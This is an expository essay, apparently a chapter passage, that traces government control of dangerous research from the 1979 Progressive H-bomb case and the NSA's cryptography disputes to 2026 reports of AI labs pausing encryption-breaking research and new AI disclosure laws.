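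The first serious refusal to comply with nuclear secrecy came from *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little training in physics, finished an article for the magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb's design.

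The Progressive asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. When the magazine said it would publish anyway, the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren accepted that some of the article's information was already public. But he found that the article also contained concepts that were not, and that it explained the weapon more fully and accurately than any public source. Finding and combining the relevant facts took skill, so they could be more dangerous collected in one article than scattered across a library.

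Warren did not think that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that required a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and build one sooner. He cited the French physicists of the late 1930s as an example of how easily researchers can miss a basic idea. According to another article before the court, their equation neglected the further fissions that each generation of neutrons causes, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

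The magazine argued that the information was relatively easy to find and that the public needed it to judge the government's policy. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American one. He saw "no plausible reason" why people needed technical details to debate nuclear weapons. His main argument was that if he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously harm press freedom but a later court could correct the error, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war that nobody could undo.

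This argument would be stronger if Warren had estimated how much the article increased the risk of war. If any increase, however small, outweighs the freedom to publish, the government could suppress almost anything about nuclear weapons. Warren partly addressed this problem by limiting the injunction to the technical passages, but he gave no clear test for deciding whether a less detailed article could be published.

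The experts disagreed about how much was new. Bethe testified for the government that public sources did not reveal the design. A statement for the other side drew on one of his own articles on the hydrogen bomb. Warren concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions" on the question.

The injunction lasted about six months. Wellerstein writes that the appeal judges doubted Morland's work could be secret when he had derived it from readily available information. Someone else then published essentially the same material, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 without deciding whether the Constitution allows the government to control private ideas in this way.

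Officials have used the power cautiously since. Under rules from 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can declare privately created information to be Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The ban remains in the U.S. Code, under *Communication of Restricted Data*.

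## Cryptography: a field where researchers resisted state control

In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted powers over cryptography (the science of secret codes) like those the government claimed over nuclear secrets, but it never got them. University researchers kept publishing, and in 1985 the White House adopted a general policy against restricting basic research.

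### How strangers can agree on a secret

Until the 1970s, governments held most of the world's knowledge of codes. The American codebreaker William Friedman made nine inventions between 1933 and 1944. Two were so sensitive that the Army never applied for patents on them. Four of his patent applications were still secret when the House Committee on Government Operations published *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

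With a traditional code, both sides need the same secret key, so they must share it safely before they can exchange messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key, even if someone else reads everything they send.

Suppose Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Ann secretly chooses 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 8. Ben secretly chooses 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends Ann the remainder, 19. Ann then raises 19 to the power of 6, Ben raises 8 to the power of 15, and each divides the result by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key, because each has in effect raised 5 to the power of 6 × 15. An eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs one of the secret numbers to find the key. Finding one is easy with numbers this small, but no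 publicly known method could do it in a reasonable time with numbers hundreds of digits long.

A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, in which a person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a second key private to unlock them. About 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford Magazine. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without secret material, but an internal history shows that it still regarded their technique as classified.

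### The letter of 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, export rules that covered encryption devices and technical data about them, as well as weapons. Since foreigners could read the journals, publishing a paper might count as exporting it. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from Science found that he worked for the NSA.

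Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought publication was legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not go to prison for him, and advised against letting his two students present their papers. In October, the students stood on stage while Hellman presented the papers for them. Nobody prosecuted him. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own, and the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work.

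In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. It added that a review with precise guidelines and proper safeguards might be lawful. The department kept this opinion private until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980, so researchers who feared prosecution did not know until then that the government's lawyers largely agreed with them.

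### Davida's secrecy order

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and a university foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida received an order not to discuss the invention with anyone except federal agents. It was issued at the NSA's request under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. He faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disobeyed. The order included no end date, no explanation and no way to appeal.

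The order was hard to enforce at a university. Davida first heard of it by telephone, while students waiting to see him listened to the conversation. His department's secretary might have sent the technical report to anyone who asked for it. Davida was supposed to name the recipients, which would have drawn his colleagues into the case.

Newspapers soon reported the story, and Davida received notice on 15 June that the order had been withdrawn. Inman blamed a middle manager and said the material was already public. The applicants had not used the formal procedure for challenging an order. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), Bremer instead credited the withdrawal to action by the university's administrators.

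Inman had personally approved another order that spring, on a cheap voice scrambler designed by a group led by Carl Nicolai. NSA reviewers had disagreed about the danger, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security". The agency withdrew the order in October, after more bad publicity. Inman later remarked that the affair had helped market the scrambler.

These cases were unusual. The Patent Office issued 243 secrecy orders in 1979, and 200 of them covered applications that already carried classification markings, so most of the people affected were used to working in secret. The system survived the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) reported that 5,520 orders were in effect at the end of September 2014.

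### Grants, a failed bill and voluntary review

The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, agreed to let the agency review cryptography proposals. But the NSA had approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA, because, according to the agency's internal history, the proposal was too vague for anyone to notice the threat.

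In August 1980 a foundation official told Adleman that the foundation would not pay for parts of his latest project. Inman telephoned the next day to offer NSA money. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify the results. Inman told Science that the NSA only wanted to start funding such work. But his letters to the foundation had warned that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) by Mitchel Wallerstein, a staff consultant at the National Academies. The foundation funded Adleman after all, on condition that he let it review any results that might need classifying.

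Inman had meanwhile sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. Inman then made his case in public, which no NSA director had done before. In a speech in January 1979, he said that academic work could lead foreign governments to improve their codes and could expose weaknesses in American ones. He wanted any restrictions to cover only a small core of information, with judicial review and compensation.

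At his request, the American Council on Education set up a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of them sought security clearance, so the outside members had to take the NSA's word about the danger. In May 1980 the group voted 7 to 1 to consider some form of control before publication. They rejected a compulsory system and in 1981 recommended a voluntary one.

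Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes or delays it wanted. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that basic research in this field could not be separated from practical use, and that voluntary review could become compulsory.

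By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It raised concerns about two and settled both with their authors. Yet Pierce (1984) judged in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the system had failed because researchers mostly ignored it. Pierce was relying on a 1982 book, and 46 papers is a sizeable number for a field that then published fewer than 100 a year. But some of them may have come from MIT, which already sent the NSA all its cryptography results. Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as cryptography spread.

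The scheme resembles Breit's wartime committee, but the reviewers' position was different. Physicists in 1940 could see why a uranium paper was dangerous, and many of them feared a German bomb. Hellman had asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, and they wouldn't tell him. An agency that can't explain the danger has to ask researchers to trust it, and the Meyer letter and the secrecy orders had left them with little trust in the NSA.

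### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Officials also used export rules against other fields. In August 1982, Pierce notes, they forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, was already studying how far such controls should go. The National Academies published its report as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

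The Corson panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- it was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
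- it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit;
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, if the work did not need classifying, the government could ask only for limits on foreign participants and 60 days to suggest changes to a paper. It could not order those changes. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning that America should stay ahead by doing better research. It doubted that the NSA's voluntary review would suit other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and one agency understood all of their work.

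President Reagan went further in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It said that federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, agencies had to use classification, preferably deciding to do so before they awarded the grant. This removed most of the Corson panel's middle ground between unrestricted and classified research. Physics Today welcomed the directive as "a milestone" in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*.

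But the directive made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which left the Atomic Energy Act and the export laws in place. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticized this exception as a loophole. The directive's definition of fundamental research also excluded proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. A university AI project with a federal grant can therefore rely on NSDD-189, but the directive doesn't cover a frontier lab's privately funded work on its next model.

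### Bernstein and the right to publish code

The government kept considerable control over encryption products by requiring companies to get a licence to export them. The internet made this awkward, since posting a program online also made it available abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, sued in February 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. The department later clarified that he could publish the paper describing his method, but not the source code or the instructions, according to the court's Office of the Circuit Executive.

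In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Bernstein's lower-court victory by two votes to one. The majority ruled that cryptographers' source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected expression and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it before publication. Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of code to mathematicians' use of equations. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes her description of Snuffle's code as "text intended for human understanding".

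This ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September the Ninth Circuit (1999) withdrew it so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and that hearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but lost in 2003 because the judge found that he lacked standing (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). According to Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, a government lawyer had by then told the court that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules.

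Bernstein thus got most of the freedom he wanted without a lasting precedent. But in a separate case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Neither court ruled out all government restrictions on it.

### What officials already knew

Inman told Congress in 1980 that the government had studied each of the academics' ideas years earlier, "either directly or with some of its collaborators". Outsiders had no way to check this, but he was probably right about the most important idea, public-key cryptography. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis had shown by 1970 that public-key methods were possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange in 1974. GCHQ disclosed their work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

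GCHQ's lead over the universities was therefore about two years for key exchange and four for RSA. Outsiders found the same methods despite GCHQ's secrecy, which kept its own mathematicians from getting public credit for more than twenty years.

The other hidden discovery concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a code that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened DES, and they were right about the key. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA wanted a 48-bit key instead of IBM's 64-bit key, and that the two settled on 56 bits. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker had only 1/256 as many keys to try as under IBM's original choice.

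Critics were also suspicious of the tables that DES uses to scramble data, because IBM would not fully explain their design. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in the results that reveal the key. The attack worked well on several other codes, but DES was surprisingly resistant.

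Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. The IBM team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables that critics distrusted specifically to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because disclosing them would have revealed a powerful way to break other codes. The secret lasted about 16 years, much longer than the British lead in public-key cryptography. Meanwhile, designers elsewhere produced codes that the attack could break.

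### Why the bomb was easier to keep secret, and where AI fits

Research on codes was cheap because Diffie and Hellman needed only mathematical ideas and an ordinary university salary, so the NSA could not know who might make the next discovery. Testing ideas about bombs required reactors and enrichment plants, which few organisations other than governments could afford. Frontier AI is closer to bomb research in this respect. When a training run costs billions of dollars, a government can speak to nearly everyone who could carry one out. But catching up costs much less than leading, as two students showed when they copied GPT-2.

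Codes also needed no scarce material. Davida told Congress that microprocessors could turn "almost abstract ideas into machines overnight". A bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, so governments can guard the material even after the design leaks. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. A lab needs huge numbers of them to train a leading model, but people can run a smaller model on a single processor. Controls on chips can therefore slow a rival developer, but they do little to stop someone who has copied a small model's weights from running it.

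Commercial demand for encryption, often given as a reason for the NSA's defeat, explains the looser export rules of the 1990s better than the failure of Inman's bill in the 1970s. American exports of cryptographic devices were worth only $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, and Inman later recalled that for years there was "no demand" for strong encryption outside governments.

Commercial demand also affects openness differently in AI. A bank has good reason to prefer a code that experts have spent years trying to break, so publishing the method helps sell the product. A customer can judge a language model by its answers without knowing how the company trained it. Demand for AI is far greater than demand for encryption ever was, but it gives labs a reason to keep their methods from rivals. It would still make them resist a government that tried to stop them from selling their models.

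The constitutional protection of speech helped the cryptographers because they wanted to publish. It does not oblige a company to publish anything, and employees who sign confidentiality agreements give up some of their freedom to publish. The *Progressive* case shows that a judge may block publication if the feared harm is great enough. Fletcher's argument is also harder to apply to model weights, because it depended on people reading source code to understand ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights that way. A training method written up as a paper would have a stronger claim to protection.

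Hellman later said he had followed his ego in the dispute, telling himself "you've got a tiger by the tail" instead of working out what was right. A documentary about the atomic bomb made him see how dangerous that had been. Inman also changed his mind, saying that if he faced the choice again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' secrets.

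Hellman's career and reputation depended on publishing, so the NSA was asking him to give up something valuable. A frontier lab that already keeps its training methods secret gives up very little if a government asks it to continue. An AI researcher at a university is in much the same position as Hellman, but has less to disclose about the largest models.

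## What governments now ask AI labs to withhold and to reveal

The US government asked very little of AI labs until they had stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods in March 2023, and the White House first asked labs to guard their model weights four months later. Since then, officials have asked labs to keep some work from the public and to show more of their work to the government.

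### The labs closed first

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so officials already saw AI as a security matter when GPT-4 came out. But those rules covered chips and the means of making them, so a company could still publish how it trained a model.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, voluntarily committed at the White House to protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal employees, and to treat them as "core intellectual property for their business". Most of the companies already had good commercial reasons to do what the government was asking.

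That October, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. 30,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would take a little over three months to reach that total. Companies had to tell officials, but not the public, about their safety tests and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

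| Date | Step | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts chip sales to China | Hardware |
| February to March 2023 | Google reportedly delays papers, OpenAI withholds GPT-4's method, and Anthropic says it generally keeps capabilities research private | Methods |
| July 2023 | Companies promise the White House to guard unreleased weights | Weights |
| October 2023 | Biden orders reports on very large training runs | Information for officials |
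| January 2025 | Commerce Department restricts exports of some weights | Weights |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department abandons that rule | Weights |
| October 2026 | Anthropic reportedly pauses cryptography research at the NSA's request | Research in one field |

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI did not mention any government among its reasons for withholding how it built the model. The labs may have expected officials to take an interest later, but there is no good evidence that this shaped their publication rules.

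### Export law and model weights

American export law restricts private technology more than published technology. The Export Administration Regulations exempt technology once anyone can read it and pass it on, for example in a journal or on a website. They also exempt the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. A company could therefore post a controlled technology online without a licence, but if it keeps the technology private, it may need a licence even to explain it to a foreign employee in California, because the law treats that conversation as an export.

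In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend export controls to the most advanced models. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to most countries. The rule exempted weights anyone could download and closed models weaker than the best open one, so a strong open release would have freed some closed models from control. The rule did not cover training methods, so a lab could have published a full account of how it made a model whose weights it needed a licence to export.

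On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Two months later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration encouraged companies to release open weights, partly so that other countries would build on American models. Officials then wanted at least some American AI to be more open than the leading labs had chosen to make it.

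### Contracts, cleared staff and a state-run project

Government contracts can restrict a lab's research more directly, because the government can classify work a company does for it. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run a model at Los Alamos for research that included nuclear security, and that researchers with security clearances would advise on its use. In July the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

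Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, on a filter to catch conversations about building nuclear weapons. Officials could not share secret weapons data to train the filter, so they gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. The company used artificial conversations to build and test the filter, and reported 96 percent accuracy in early tests. In this case, long-standing nuclear secrecy rules affected what Claude would tell people but gave Anthropic no reason to hide how it had trained Claude.

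Some people want or at least expect the state to go much further. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence. He argued that the labs protected their discoveries so poorly that China could steal the most important ones. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AI as capable as people, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

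*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposed such a project. They thought China would notice it and might sabotage it rather than accept permanent American superiority. A secret laboratory would be hard to hide because it needs power stations and enormous data centres. This objection is strong against a secret project but weaker against moving the existing labs' most sensitive work under government security, since rivals already know where those labs are.

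In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists computing power and government data for research with AI. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't take over any frontier lab. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that leaves them to regulate themselves, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls and independent audits.

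### China's travel limits and draft controls

Chinese officials seem to have worried about what AI researchers might disclose before they worried about what labs published. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, partly in case they gave away confidential information. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. DeepSeek was publishing its weights and technical reports at the time, but its researchers also knew which experiments had failed and what the company planned to try next.

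On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but could let foreigners use it through a website or an API. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

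Like American export law, the draft exempts technology that is already public, so a lab that expects tighter rules has a reason to publish early. Exports of open-source technology would go through a simpler licensing procedure. If that procedure applied to new releases of open weights, officials would get a chance to object before a company published them, which American export law doesn't provide.

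The timing is similar to that in the United States. Alibaba began keeping its largest model closed in September 2025, more than a year before the ministry's proposal, so it became more secretive without export controls.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

The most serious American intervention so far concerns research on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it began with private talks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected in this research. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

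The administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pause their AI-powered cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that all three companies had done so at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had held back since October. Google's research had nearly stopped in November. Three days before the Reuters report, the New York Times had reported that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

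On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless published four papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the grid point closest to a given position becomes very hard in hundreds of dimensions. Many of the newer codes that should withstand quantum computers depend on the difficulty of such problems. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper described an attack, while the other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

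The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2¹⁰⁰. Even 2¹⁰⁰ steps is far too many to be practical, and the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has built. A panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the new US standards. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) also described it as no threat to current systems.

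Anthropic may have finished this work before the pause, or the NSA may have asked it to stop only research on codes already in use. Either way, the agency's request did not keep all of the company's new cryptography secret.

Two days later the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to the newer codes at once. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice that night.

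In a short statement on 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its new standards. It also promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old ones. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to have assessed only the published lattice papers. The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the unpublished discovery was new and valid.

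Outsiders soon began guessing what officials were hiding. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to secure websites. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Officials have confirmed neither claim. Norris Bradbury foresaw this kind of problem in 1946, when he advised against telling the Philadelphia physicists which passage to delete.

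Cryptographers call a code broken when an attack is much faster than the designers expected, even if it is still impractical. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key. So a break can be real without being an immediate threat, although the public cannot tell whether the actual attack resembles this example.

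By the time Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on 5 December, bitcoin had fallen sharply and some people were worried about their bank accounts. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that officials and companies had coordinated that day's messages to calm them. The companies said they had "promptly" told the government about the weaknesses, but they did not say when they found them, so outsiders cannot check that claim.

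In the statement, Anthropic and OpenAI also politely objected to further restrictions. They wrote that codes become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from finding the same things. But they were adding safeguards to their models, including those they use internally, to stop the models from helping develop attacks on widely used codes.

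The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules to replace the pause. People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography would need security clearances, the agency would get a "first look" at significant results, and companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Many of the labs' researchers are foreign and might have trouble getting clearances. One source said some could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

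### Who decided, and under what authority

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials when they decided to withhold their methods, but the NSA initiated the pause in research. Soghoian writes that the agency "shut down" the research, while Reuters' sources said the companies agreed to a request. Nobody has publicly identified a legal order. Reuters could not establish whether the new rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

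The government's usual powers are poorly suited to these findings. Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification lists cryptology among the subjects officials may classify, but only if the government owns or controls the information or someone produced it for the government. A theorem that a private lab proves with its own money does not clearly qualify. The NSA's analysis of that theorem qualifies, and work under a government contract might.

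The other laws have gaps too. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, and the government can issue an invention secrecy order only if someone has applied for a patent. Export law could stop a lab from sharing an unpublished attack with foreign colleagues, but it exempts published research, so it does little to prevent publication. A court might also find an order not to publish unconstitutional, although the judge in the *Progressive* case did not.

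On 5 December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, appealed instead to a voluntary agreement, saying the companies should act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The government can remind companies of that commitment, but the accord does not obviously let the NSA direct their research.

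The companies still have good reasons to cooperate. The government buys their models and could cause them trouble in other ways. VandeHei also reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is true, the agency has influence over products as well as research. Some executives may also agree with the agency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when."

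Like the Breit committee, this arrangement lacks legal force, since the AI companies seem to have held back research only because an agency asked them to. The NSA's task is easier in one way, because it needs only a few labs to cooperate. If each lab independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them will is about 86 percent for three labs, compared with 60 percent for ten. But this calculation leaves out foreign labs, which have made the NSA no promises.

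The differences from 1940 are more worrying for researchers. Breit's reviewers read finished papers and let the physicists continue their work, while the NSA asked companies to stop theirs. Breit also expected the physicists to publish eventually, with the original dates to protect their credit, and most of his reviewers were scientists in the field. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian as saying of the NSA that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield". The agency also breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody repairs.

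Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Such secrecy would have a precedent, since the designers of DES kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years. But the agency's urgent advice to government networks is some evidence that at least part of the discovery was new to it.

The NSA's reported proposals are closer to the system that followed Breit's committee than to the committee itself. Under that system, the National Defense Research Committee required clearances and split scientists into separate teams. The proposals would also go further than the voluntary review of the 1980s, when authors sent the NSA their manuscripts and could ignore its advice. Labs might now have to show the NSA a result before deciding whether to write a paper.

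| Question | Training methods | Cryptography findings | NSA's reported proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The company | The companies, in consultation with the government | Apparently the NSA, though its authority is unclear |
| What is secret? | Data, training procedure and often model size | The algorithms affected, the attacks and the dates of discovery | Sensitive results from cryptography research with AI |
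| What enforces it? | Contracts, internal review and trade secret law | Company security and a wish to cooperate | Security clearances; penalties unknown |
| When does it end? | When secrecy no longer pays | No date announced | Unknown |

### What disclosure laws require

While the NSA was asking labs to withhold research, laws in several American states and the European Union were requiring them to reveal more. But these laws are mainly about safety, and the most detailed information they require often goes to officials rather than the public.

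| Law | What the public can read | What officials or auditors receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
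| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, reports of serious incidents and access for evaluations |

California's law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security from the public version, but they must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full text for five years. The state can also keep incident reports out of public records.

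New York has the same revenue threshold and fines companies up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may learn things about a company that outsiders cannot, but the audit checks whether the company follows its safety rules, so a rival would learn little from the result about how to train a better model.

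The European law comes closest to requiring openness about methods. A developer must prepare documents on a model's architecture, size, training process, data and computing power, and give them to the European Commission's AI Office if it asks. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that publish a model's weights and architecture under a free licence are exempt from some of these requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls a systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

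A company covered by all these laws must publish a safety framework, a report on each new frontier model and a summary of its training data. It can still keep a model's size, hardware, computing power and training method from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A separate California law, AB 2013, also requires developers to post a training data summary. The AI company xAI sued to block that law, arguing that even a summary would expose trade secrets.

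The rules on withholding and the rules on revealing both give officials more information about the labs, so they conflict less than they first appear to. The public learns more about how companies manage risk, but rivals and independent researchers still can't reproduce the companies' work.

### A new state secrecy system, or an excuse for commercial secrecy?

These events may show a state secrecy system forming around AI. VandeHei likened the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". In nuclear physics, the government introduced oaths and clearances within months of the Breit committee, and the Atomic Energy Act followed only six years after the committee. A few private companies doing cryptography research with AI now tell an intelligence agency about dangerous discoveries before anyone else, and may soon need its clearances to continue.

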